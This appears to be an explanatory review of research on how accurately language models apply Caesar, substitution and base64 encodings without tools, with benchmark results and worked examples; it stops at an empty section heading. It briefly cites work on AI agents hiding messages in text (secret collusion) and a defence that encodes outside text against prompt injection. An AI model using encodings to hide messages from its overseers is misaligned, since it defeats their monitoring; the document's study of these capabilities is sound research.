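# How reliably language models carry out ciphers, encodings and arithmetic coding without tools

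## What does it mean for a language model to run a cipher or a code without tools?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people use one to write prose or computer code, but they can also ask it to shift every letter of a sentence three places along the alphabet, write a word in base64, or compute the hash of a password. Conventional software carries out such instructions correctly every time. A language model has no separate component for running procedures, so it generates the encoded sentence the same way it generates an email, one small piece at a time, and the result is sometimes right. Unaided execution means carrying out a procedure only by generating text, without a code interpreter, calculator or other outside program.

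Ciphers are useful for testing language models because each input has exactly one correct output and new test items are easy to generate. For this reason, Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, proposed Caesar ciphers as a test that a model can't pass by memorising the answers. There is also a security question about whether a model could hide messages in ordinary-looking text, as steganographic encoders do, without a program to help it.

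### Tokens, letters and bits

A language model's basic training task is to predict the next word in Internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training shapes everything the model later does, including ciphers. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are chunks of text that it reads and writes as single pieces. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the process on the longer text.

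A token averages about four characters of English, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Token boundaries don't follow syllables or any other rule a reader would guess. For example, OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits "tiktoken is great!" into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it.

This matters for ciphers because a standard model receives each token as an identifying number, not as letters, and looks up a list of learned values for that number. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the number for "berry" doesn't show that it contains two r's. The model can learn this only from its training text, and it has to learn spellings separately for different tokens, even when they come from the same word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong,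 2026) lists sixteen ways of writing "strawberry", with different capitals and preceding punctuation, that together use 22 distinct tokens.

A computer stores the letter c as the eight bits 01100011, and some encodings operate on those bits. A model that receives "cat" as a single token doesn't receive its three letters or twenty-four bits, so it has to supply both from memory before using them.

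How much this handicaps models in practice has changed over time. *StochasTok* (Sims, 2025) still described models as struggling disproportionately with questions about the inside of a token, such as counting letters. In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues wrote that many models had improved at counting the r's in "strawberry", but that recent ones still failed on small variants of the question. They also trained two models of about 800 million parameters on identical data, mixing spelling information into the token values of only one. That model counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, against 12.6% for the other. Both scored zero when asked to write a word backwards, and mostly wrote it forwards. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how commercial models would perform. But the experiment does suggest that having access to letters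 and being able to operate on them in order are separate abilities, both of which a cipher requires.

### Answering at once and writing out the steps

A standard model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it answers immediately, everything the answer requires has to fit into that computation. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it can read the earlier steps as it produces each new one, so the text serves as working memory.

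Models can do some multi-step work without writing out the steps. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) gave models problems whose solution determined the language of the reply. For example, a model had to reply in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English otherwise. They capped replies at ten tokens, so a model had to make the comparison before it wrote its first word. GPT-4.5, the best of the 18 models they tested, chose the correct language on about 75% of the 4,000 items. Hagendorff and Fabi could not rule out that some models used shortcuts, and comparing two small sums takes only a few steps anyway.

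Writing out the steps made a large difference for ciphers, at least in the older models. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) seven-letter words to decode from shift ciphers. Each word consisted of a three-letter token and a four-letter token, so that differences in tokenization wouldn't make some words easier than others. When the prompt gave one solved example and asked for just the answer, GPT-4 decoded no words correctly for most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to work letter by letter (to decode "fgnl" in rot-13, write f -> s, g -> t, n -> a, l -> y, and then "stay"), its average accuracy rose to 32%. It was nearly perfect when it wrote out its steps for an equivalent task that used sequences of numbers instead of letters.

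So GPT-4 didn't fail because of the adding and subtracting. Writing letters on separate lines plausibly helps both by dividing the work and by splitting up multi-letter tokens, since a letter on its own is usually a single token. This can't be the full explanation, though, or the 32% figure would have been much higher.

Reasoning models produce a long chain of thought without being prompted to, because their developers trained them to, but the user may not be able to read it. OpenAI bills for these reasoning tokens as output but does not show them as answer text, so nobody can tell from a one-word reply whether the model answered at once or first wrote thousands of words of working. This still counts as unaided execution, since the model generated all of the working itself.

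### Keeping the tools out

Even when a model is connected to tools, other software runs the code and the model only generates text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, describes the sequence. The programmer's application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model may respond with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application runs the tool and sends back the result, which the model uses to write its final answer. Without tools, the model has to produce the answer by generating text alone.

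That makes the condition fairly easy to arrange through a programming interface (an API). The evaluator lists no tools, or sets the tool-choice option to "none", which OpenAI says imitates a request with no functions. The evaluator can also check the output, since OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* explains that the response includes a separate item recording the call when the model uses the code interpreter. Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o through API requests without external tools. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on a provider can run an openly published model on a private machine.

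Chat products differ because they may run code to produce an answer. ChatGPT writes and runs Python code for some data-analysis tasks, according to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*. Since 2025, the model has often decided whether to do so. When OpenAI (2025) released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, it announced that it had trained them to decide when to use tools, and Fortune (2025) reported the company's claim that they would do so without specific prompting. If a user asks such a product for the hash of a sentence, a correct answer may come from Python, so a screenshot of it shows that the product can compute hashes but not that the model can do so unaided. Default settings also vary, and Mistral AI ships its chat product, Le Chat, with the code interpreter switched off. OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when given a Python interpreter,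 and warned against comparing that figure with the scores of models without tools.

A model working without tools may still write code, as long as nothing runs it. One of Musawi and Lu's prompts told the model to write a Python function for the cipher and then give the answer. Nobody ran the function, so it served as a chain of thought written in Python.

### Applying a key and finding one

A cipher's key is the setting that determines how it changes a message, such as the number of places to shift each letter. Unaided execution here means applying a known rule with a known key. Musawi and Lu, for example, stated the shift in every prompt. Breaking a cipher whose key is unknown is cryptanalysis, which requires the separate skills of searching through possible keys and recognising when the output looks like language. This search is trivial for a shift cipher, which has only 25 keys to try.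 A cipher that replaces letters according to an arbitrary table has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible tables, so the codebreaker has to work from letter frequencies and guesses about likely words.

Guessing is a legitimate way to break a cipher but a fault when carrying one out, and language models are prone to it. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 to shift each letter of a coded sentence back by 13, and it correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When they enciphered the same sentence with a shift of 12 and told GPT-4 the shift, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The second answer is fluent English and starts with the right letter, but it is useless as a decoding.

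Base64 and hash functions have no key in their basic forms, and their rules are public. Applying those rules forwards is execution. Recovering an unknown input from its hash is cryptanalysis.

### The procedures

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The Caesar cipher is a shift of 3, which turns CAT into FDW, and rot-13 is a shift of 13.

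A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table. A shift cipher is a substitution cipher in which a single number determines the whole table.

Base64 is a public encoding that writes every three bytes (units of eight bits) as four printable characters, so "cat" becomes "Y2F0". It is used to carry arbitrary data through systems that accept only text, and it does not keep the data secret.

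A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, and by design, changing one letter of the input scrambles the entire output.

Arithmetic coding is a compression method that represents a message as an interval between 0 and 1. It narrows the interval once per symbol, by more for less probable symbols. A decoder that uses the same probabilities can recover the message from any number inside the final interval.

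How hard a cipher or code is to carry out by writing text depends mostly on how much the writer has to remember from step to step, how exact the numbers have to be, and what happens after a mistake.

| Procedure | State carried from step to step | Numerical precision | Effect of one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher | Only the place reached in the text | Whole numbers up to 26 | One wrong letter |
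| Substitution cipher | Only the place reached in the text | None, only table look-ups | One wrong letter |
| Base64 | The bits of the current three-byte group | Exact six-bit values | Stays within the group, unless a character goes missing and misaligns the rest |
| Hash function (SHA-256) | 256 bits of internal state, updated in every round | Exact sums of 32-bit numbers | Ruins the whole output |
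| Arithmetic coding | The two ends of the current interval | More digits with every symbol, unless the coder rescales | A miscalculated end misplaces every later interval |

### Scoring the answer

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if all of it is correct, though in practice evaluators allow some leniency. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026), a benchmark of four compression algorithms, ignores capitalization and accepts decimal numbers within 0.001 of the correct value. That tolerance is generous for arithmetic coding, because three decimal places specify only about ten bits of a message, so an answer can pass and still decode to the wrong text.

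Character error rate gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the answer into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text, so lower is better. Edit similarity uses the same count of edits but ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), so higher is better.

Pass@5 is the share of problems on which at least one of five attempts is an exact match. Maveli and colleagues treat it as a ceiling on what the model can do, separate from its reliability in a single attempt. The two can differ widely. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The higher rate is useful only if someone can tell which of the five attempts is correct.

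In a round-trip test, a model encodes a message and then decodes the result, and it passes only if it recovers the original exactly. The test misses errors that cancel out. If a model told to shift letters by 3 shifts them by 4 in both directions, it passes, even though anyone decoding its coded text with the correct shift would get the wrong message.

Suppose a model has to encode "strawberry" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "vwudzehuub", but the model writes "vwudzehuua", getting only the last letter wrong, where the shift wraps around to the start of the alphabet. The answer scores 0 on exact match, but its character error rate of 0.1 and edit similarity of 0.9 make it look nearly correct. Pass@5 still counts the problem as solved if any of the other four attempts is right. The round trip fails because a correct decoder returns "strawberrx".

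The same gap between character accuracy and exact matches appears in real results. In December 2024, Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o on nonsense words with a shift of 6 and told it to output only the answer. Its character error rate was 0.39, so roughly six characters in ten were right, but it did not get a single text exactly right.

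## How reliably do models apply Caesar and substitution ciphers when they are told the key?

Models' accuracy depends partly on factors that don't affect an ordinary program, such as which shift the cipher uses and how likely the hidden message is as English text. In 2023, GPT-4 could decode most sentences with a shift of 3 but almost none with a shift of 2. An early reasoning model closed much of that gap a year later, though it still did better on likely messages than on unlikely ones. The main experiments used models from 2023 to early 2025, so models from 2026 may do better.

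### Common shifts and rare ones

McCoy and colleagues enciphered 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices with every shift from 1 to 25 and asked the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. Each prompt included the shift and one English sentence with its coded form, but no instruction to show working.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

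GPT-4 scored 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2. Frequency in the training text explains this gap better than difficulty does, because all 25 shifts require the same procedure and a shift of 2 should, if anything, be easier than a shift of 3 because it involves less counting. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large collection of web text, and found that 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common shifts. People explaining ciphers use 1 because it is the simplest example and 3 because Julius Caesar used it. Forum users write puzzle hints and spoilers with a shift of 13, known as rot-13, which appears about 60 times as often as rot-2. Frequency in C4 doesn't fully explain the scores, since GPT-4 did worse on rot-13 than on shifts of 1 or 3 even though rot-13 is by far the most common. GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of tutorials and forum posts from C4, but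 that is a guess.

Tokenization doesn't explain the pattern, at least not in a simple way. When McCoy and colleagues asked the models to spell 1,000 words that each form a single token, GPT-3.5 got 99.8% right and GPT-4 got 99.9%. The models could produce a word's letters on request, but at most shifts they couldn't change every letter and write the result in one go.

The errors also differed at rare shifts. GPT-4's output was on average 3.4 character edits away from the correct sentence with a shift of 13, compared with 68.4 with a shift of 10, where the output often had nothing to do with the input. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. With a shift of 2, words from the instructions appeared in the answers, so that "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" became "This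 decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time."

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare shifts were harder for GPT-4 than common ones under the same prompt. The evidence doesn't show that GPT-4 was incapable of using rare shifts.

### Why written working helped only partly

Working letter by letter raised GPT-4's average score on seven-letter words from near zero to 32%, and GPT-4 was almost perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters. To find out why the other two-thirds of cases failed, Prabhakar and colleagues sorted their words into five groups by their probability under GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. The most probable group contained words such as "mariner" and "paywall", and the least probable contained strings such as "xcbrouw". They tested GPT-4 on 100 words from each group at all 25 shifts, which let them separate three influences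 on its accuracy.

GPT-4's accuracy depended partly on the probability of the correct answer. With a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. With a shift of 4, the figures were 53% and 8%.

Another factor was memorisation. GPT-4's accuracy peaked at a shift of 13, which makes sense if it had seen a lot of rot-13 in training. A model that counted along the alphabet should do worst at 13, because that is the furthest any letter has to move, since a longer shift can be made as a shorter one in the opposite direction.

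The remaining influence is what Prabhakar and colleagues call noisy reasoning. If GPT-4 decodes a letter by counting along the alphabet, with a small chance of error at each place, its accuracy should depend on how far it has to count. For a shift of n, that is min(n, 26 − n) places, since going back 25 is the same as going forward 1. Accuracy should therefore fall as the shift grows towards 13 and then recover. GPT-4's accuracy followed this pattern, apart from the peak at 13. Its mistakes also fit this account. A shift of 22 can be undone by counting 22 places back or 4 places forward, and GPT-4 sometimes counted 4 places back. In a regression that included all these influences, each had a clear effect of its own (p < 10⁻¹⁵). Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

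Working step by step helped GPT-4 only if it wrote the decoded letters down. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to go through the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell back to roughly the level of an immediate answer. Whether the worked example in the prompt was correct hardly mattered. GPT-4 did about as well after an example full of random letters, so it was probably copying the example's layout while relying on its training for how the cipher works.

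This table compares GPT-4's working with its final answers. Counts are out of 100 words, and "working right" means that every letter in GPT-4's list was correct.

| Words and shift | Working right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable words, shift 4 | 26 | 53 |
| Most probable words, shift 13 | 16 | 70 |
| Least probable words, shift 4 | 21 | 8 |
| Least probable words, shift 13 | 16 | 26 |

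With probable words, GPT-4 often made a mistake in its working but still wrote the correct word. This happened for 55 of the 100 words at a shift of 13, where GPT-4 could plausibly have recalled the answer directly from the coded word. With improbable words at a shift of 4, GPT-4 got every letter of 21 words right in its working but then gave a wrong final answer for 14 of them. Across the whole range of shifts, it would generally have scored higher if it had joined up the letters from its working.

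### The pull towards likely text

A language model's training rewards it for predicting likely text, and a cipher doesn't care whether a message is likely. McCoy and colleagues describe the conflict with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an answer given the coded text to two other quantities:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

If the key is known, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so how likely the answer is as English makes no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives several candidates a nonzero first factor, and the second factor then helps to choose between them. The paper claims only that a model's errors should look as if it calculated these two quantities, not that it does so.

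One of their test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" in rot-13. Suppose a model's reading of the coded letters favours "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". Combining the two makes "own" 50 times as likely as "owl", even though the model read the letters quite well. GPT-4 did answer "own", and in another sentence it turned "otters" into "others". Over a set of such sentences, each with one word changed to something grammatical but odd, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary word more often than the correct one.

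The effect on whole sentences was just as large. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original news sentences. In the hardest condition, McCoy and colleagues replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length and then shuffled the word order. Neither change makes the letters harder to shift, but GPT-4's accuracy fell to 13%.

When a model decodes ordinary English, this pull often helps by repairing small slips. When it encodes, the correct output is a string like "tbireanapr" ("governance" in rot-13), and knowledge of English is little help in choosing the next letter. GPT-4 encoded that word as "tbinapr", which decodes to "govance". In that test it encoded 21% of ordinary sentences correctly and 11% of the unlikely ones, well below its 51% for decoding. A slip in coded text is also harder to notice, because the correct version looks just as random as the wrong one.

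A model is most likely to recover a message that a reader could have partly guessed anyway. It is least reliable on passwords, reference numbers, unusual names and text that is already in code, such as a message that someone wants to encipher twice.

### An early reasoning model on the same test

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, OpenAI's September 2024 reasoning model, on the same shift-cipher sentences as its predecessors. It decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but it still decoded likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones, a gap that its extra training might have been expected to narrow.

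The difference between common and rare shifts shrank much more. On ordinary sentences, o1-preview was about equally accurate with shifts of 12 and 13 (rot-13), whereas the older models had shown a stark difference. o1-preview did better with rot-13 only on less probable sentences. Even on ordinary sentences, though, it used far more tokens in its hidden reasoning for a shift of 12.

McCoy and colleagues could count those tokens but not read them, so they couldn't tell where the remaining errors came from. They suggest that text generation may be biased towards likely strings, in the hidden reasoning as well as in the final answer, or that a reasoning model may generate several lines of reasoning and select one that ends in a plausible sentence. Models whose reasoning can be read provide some evidence for the second explanation.

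### Decoding, encoding and assembling the answer

Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on 25 short English phrases, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 phrases of nonsense words. They used shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12 in both directions. When the prompt set no rules for the answer's format, GPT-4o's exact-match scores at the first three shifts were as follows.

| Task | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
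|---|---|---|---|
| Decode English phrases | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decode nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode English phrases | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encode nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Each figure is based on only 25 phrases, so each phrase counts for four percentage points, but the difference between decoding and encoding is still far too large to be chance. GPT-4o listed every letter and its replacement when decoding, without being asked to, but wrote only the answer when encoding. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the direction and how much from writing out the steps.

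Musawi and Lu also tested whether GPT-4o had the right key by asking it to write a complete lookup table, from each letter to its replacement, before answering. Almost all the tables were in a valid format, and every valid one was correct. With the correct table written out, GPT-4o got 80% of English phrases right at a shift of 3, 10% at 6, 2% at 9 and none at 12. It never got above 6% on nonsense words. GPT-4o also wrote Python functions for the cipher. They all gave the correct output when Musawi and Lu ran them, but the answers GPT-4o wrote underneath were no better than with other prompts. Putting fifty solved examples in the prompt barely improved its accuracy.

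This suggests that knowing the mapping was not the main problem. GPT-4o needed to write out the mapping for each letter of the message, which a table of the whole alphabet didn't do. Even when it decoded every letter correctly, its final answer was sometimes wrong. In one case, it had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It correctly listed the twelve letters of "rakibo zlmqwe" but then answered "ranker zlmqwe", replacing a nonsense word with an English one.

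The smaller open models did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-7B got no phrase exactly right, and Qwen2.5-32B reached 14% at best.

Musawi and Lu also tried two reasoning models. QwQ-32B encoded 20% of English phrases correctly with a shift of 3 and 8% with shifts of 6 and 9, where Qwen2.5-32B had scored zero. It encoded 4% of nonsense phrases correctly with a shift of 3 and none with the other two shifts, and it decoded no nonsense phrases. That last result is not a fair measure of the model, because Musawi and Lu ran a compressed version and cut it off after 1,024 tokens. QwQ-32B repeatedly treated its decodings as possible errors because they weren't English, and it ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

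DeepSeek-R1 could be tested on only one phrase in February 2025. It expressed similar doubts but decoded the nonsense correctly after a long chain of thought. It failed all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" as "udnler coptzh". Four attempts swapped two neighbouring letters, as in "udnelr coptzh", and the other had one wrong letter. As with GPT-4o, the final answer could be wrong even when the working was correct. One phrase is weak evidence about R1 in general, but swapped letters are what one would expect if a model has trouble joining letters into an unfamiliar string, not if it miscounts the shift.

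### Memory or an unreliable procedure?

Musawi and Lu lean towards memorisation as the explanation for such results. GPT-4o did best on English phrases at a shift of 3, which is more common on the web than the other three shifts they tested, and they suggest it may also have memorised its tables and code. Prabhakar and colleagues think GPT-4 relies partly on memory and partly works through the procedure, making errors as it does so.

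Memorisation explains the immediate answers very well. GPT-4's success at shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2 is hard to explain any other way. Memorisation also accounts for the peak at 13 and for the correct rot-13 answers that followed faulty working.

Memorization explains the results on nonsense much less well. GPT-4o decoded 40% of nonsense phrases with a shift of 6 when it listed the letters, and it is very unlikely to have seen those phrases before. Its advantage at the well-known shift of 3 also disappeared on nonsense, where it did no better than at 6 or 9. A decoding procedure that the models carry out unreliably explains these results more naturally, as well as the fall in GPT-4's accuracy as the number of places to count increased.

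Part of the disagreement is about what the model is supposed to have memorised. There are only 650 combinations of a letter and a shift (26 × 25), and a model could learn all of them. Recalling each letter from memory would still be a valid way to carry out the cipher, much as a person might use a printed table. GPT-4's behaviour also doesn't prove that it was counting internally, which Prabhakar and colleagues inferred from patterns in the scores. A model that confused "four forward" with "four back" when recalling a letter pair would make the same mistakes.

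Neither explanation covers the cases where a model got every letter right and then wrote something else. Explaining those requires a third influence, the model's tendency to produce likely text. This seems to be the most persistent of the three, since o1-preview no longer depended much on the shift being a common one, as older models did, but still scored 45 points lower on the least likely sentences than on the most likely ones.

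A model can translate a cipher accurately but still reason poorly when it has to write its reasoning in that cipher.

### Other classical ciphers

None of these studies gave a model an arbitrary substitution table for all 26 letters and asked it to apply the table to a message, which would be a stricter test than any shift cipher. The closest evidence is GPT-4o's failures with its own lookup tables. Two benchmarks from 2025 cover a wider range of ciphers, but they don't give the model the key. The model must therefore identify the cipher as well as apply it, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

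Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, enciphered 262 texts about topics such as passports and bank accounts, using nine methods. They showed the model three pairs of plain and coded text, and it had to work out the rule and decode a new text exactly. Besides rot-13, the methods included Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so A becomes Z and B becomes Y, and the Polybius cipher, which replaces each letter with its position in a grid. The Vigenère cipher uses a keyword to change the shift from one letter to the next. Some other methods only rearrange the characters. These are the results for four models from 2024 and early 2025, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

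| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 83% | 38% | 60% | 73% |
| Atbash | 75% | 3% | 79% | 59% |
| Polybius | 73% | 0.4% | 79% | 44% |
| Vigenère | 2% | 1% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Reversed text | 64% | 25% | 15% | 11% |
| Swapped pairs of characters | 7% | 2% | 32% | 0.4% |

A model can't score 79% on Atbash without applying a fixed table fairly reliably to long texts. The low scores are ambiguous, because a model that fails to break a Vigenère cipher by finding its keyword might still be able to apply the keyword if it were told it.

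To test how much of the difficulty lay in identifying the method, Li and colleagues told the models which algorithm was used but still withheld the key. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by about 32 percentage points, o1-mini's by 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 5. At least for R1, a large share of the original failures had little to do with carrying out the cipher. They also mention KOR-Bench, a benchmark that supplies explicit rules and keys and is therefore closer to a test of execution.

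The poor results for reversed text are odd, since that method has no key and three examples should make it obvious. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often made mistakes on the simpler ciphers, and suggest that the models overanalyse them. Non-reasoning models more often added or left out words, or rearranged the sentence into something more fluent. Both types often got names wrong.

These models also replaced words with synonyms, which no letter-by-letter method could produce. To see how much the models guessed from context, Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's fell from 24% to 6%. So even the strongest model on this benchmark was filling in much of the text from its knowledge of English.

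The other benchmark gives models even less help. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) enciphered 501 texts with nine methods and, in their main test, gave the model neither the method nor any examples. With a Caesar shift of 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 98% of the texts exactly, GPT-4o 66% and GPT-4o mini 41%. On Atbash, the same models scored 92%, 12% and 18%. No model decoded more than 1% of the Vigenère texts, and none decoded any of the texts in Playfair, a cipher that replaces letters in pairs.

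Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on scores. One solved example for each method raised GPT-4o's Caesar score from 66% to 90%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3% on Caesar texts without examples, but 55% on rot-13 in the tests by Li and colleagues, which included three examples. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a score of 3% doesn't mean that a model can't shift letters.

Maskey and colleagues conclude that language models decode only the methods that appear in their training text and can't generalise to arbitrary substitutions. Their results and those for GPT-4's immediate answers fit the claim about training text. The claim about generalisation is too strong, because their models had to find the key as well as use it, and o1-preview had already handled ordinary sentences about as well with the rare shift of 12 as with rot-13.

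### Longer texts

Longer messages were harder for most models. Li and colleagues split their texts into a short group, averaging 70 characters, and a long group, averaging 182. The scores are averages over all nine ciphers, and the models were again not given the key.

| Model | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| o1 | 47.6% | 34.4% |
| o1-mini | 33.8% | 17.4% |
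| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 9.5% | 4.5% |

With another 110 characters to decode, GPT-4o and o1-mini lost about half their score, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost nothing. If Claude's failures had come mainly from occasional slips, its score should have fallen further. It seems instead to have decoded some ciphers reliably and failed on others, with fewer in between. The other models' scores fell, as expected, but these averages combine ciphers that a model could nearly always decode with ones it almost never could, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate per letter.

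Musawi and Lu found that accuracy fell within the first few letters. GPT-4o got the first letter of an English phrase right 87% of the time, the second 75% and the third 65%, averaged over three prompts and all four shifts. For nonsense words, the figures were 84%, 68% and 52%. The exception was English at a shift of 3 with the plain request, where GPT-4o got at least 98% right at each position.

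## How reliably do models write and read base64 and similar encodings?

In a 2024 comparison, GPT-4 handled base64 much more reliably than a shift cipher, even though base64 involves more steps. By 2025, the best model in a dedicated test could convert about half of a set of 130-character random strings without writing out any working. In tests published in October 2026, three models handled short English phrases with almost no errors.

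### How base64 works

To encode "Cat" in base64, a program looks up each letter's number, writes each number as eight bits, and splits the resulting 24 bits into four groups of six.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | C, a, t |
| Byte values | 67, 97, 116 |
| Bits in eights | 01000011 01100001 01110100 |
| The same bits in sixes | 010000 110110 000101 110100 |
| Six-bit numbers | 16, 54, 5, 52 |
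| Base64 characters | Q, 2, F, 0 |

The last step uses a fixed table in which A to Z stand for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63. Decoding reverses the steps.

Base64 splits each group of three letters into four sets of six bits, so one character can encode parts of two letters. In "Q2F0", the encoding of "Cat", the "2" contains two bits from the C and four from the a. A letter's encoding therefore depends on its neighbours and on its position in the group of three. Adding a space before "Cat" changes the result to "IENhdA==", which has no characters in common with "Q2F0".

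The equals signs are padding. When a message isn't a multiple of three bytes long, the encoder fills out the last six-bit number with zeros and adds equals signs until the final group has four characters. "Ca" becomes "Q2E=" and "C" becomes "Qw==".

Each group of four base64 characters decodes separately, so a wrong character affects only its own group. "Catdog" is "Q2F0ZG9n" in base64. If a model writes 3 instead of 2, giving "Q3F0ZG9n", the result decodes to "Cqtdog". But if it leaves out the 2, a decoder splits the remaining characters into "QF0Z" and "G9n", which decode to "@]" followed by unprintable bytes. Many programs would reject the string because its length is not a multiple of four. An extra character also shifts everything after it.

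### Words and questions in 2024

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six models could encode text and then decode it again. GPT-4 succeeded 92% of the time with base64 and 54% with the Caesar cipher. GPT-3.5 succeeded 1% of the time with the Caesar cipher and never with base64. The other four models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, failed at both.

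In the sample prompts, GPT-4 had to encode a single word, such as "environment" or "understanding". The Caesar prompts didn't state the shift, which complicates the comparison with base64. GPT-4 chose 3 in the published example, but some failures could come from using one shift to encode and another to decode. Base64 has one standard table, so all the examples on the web use the same mapping. That seems a likely reason for the gap, given how much GPT-4's accuracy with shift ciphers depended on the shift.

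GPT-4 could also make a small mistake in the base64 for "environment" and still decode it back to the right word, because the flawed string would resemble the correct encoding more than that of any other word.

In *LLMs Understand Base64*, Hartmann (2024) gave chatbots the base64 for "What is the capital of Finland?" and got the right answer. He noted that models sometimes decoded a question without answering it, or refused to respond. A correct answer is weak evidence of exact decoding, because a model that decoded only "capital" and "Finland" could still give it.

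Mistral Medium was much less successful in a test log on Nicholas Carlini's website, *base64 qanda.py.TestBase64Thought mistral medium*. The encoded question asked for the year after George Washington's birth, but the model decoded it as "What is the answer in base64?" It got the first two words right and apparently filled in the rest from its instructions, which required an answer in base64. It then gave "Zm9v" as the encoding of the word "base64", but that string encodes "foo", a placeholder word common in programming tutorials.

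*Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how much a model can do with encoded text. The researchers wanted to stop models from obeying malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside text. One defence is to encode that text before the model reads it. To see how much encoding hurts performance, they tested the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on ordinary language tasks, with the outside text as plain text, in base64 or in a Caesar cipher. Scores are comparable within a row but not between tasks.

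| Task | GPT-4 plain | GPT-4 base64 | GPT-4 Caesar | GPT-4o plain | GPT-4o base64 | GPT-4o Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.6 | 91.7 | 72.8 | 91.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 43.0 | 43.5 | 39.4 | 43.1 | 37.4 | 41.7 |
| Academic questions | 83.0 | 44.6 | 63.1 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 48.5 |
| Translation | 49.2 | 39.9 | 9.4 | 49.6 | 14.1 | 7.3 |
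| Mathematics in several languages | 38.6 | 19.1 | 7.3 | 53.1 | 5.2 | 14.2 |

GPT-4 judged film reviews as well in base64 as in plain text, but its mathematics score halved. A review contains many clues to its verdict, so a model can misread some words and still judge it correctly, while one misread digit ruins a sum. The fall in mathematics may also be partly due to the other languages in the test, since many scripts need two or three bytes per character and look quite different in base64. These scores don't measure decoding directly, but they show that a model can appear to understand base64 perfectly well when a task needs only the gist. GPT-4o lost more than GPT-4 on most of these tasks, so the newer model was not better at reading base64.

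### Random strings and long strings in 2025

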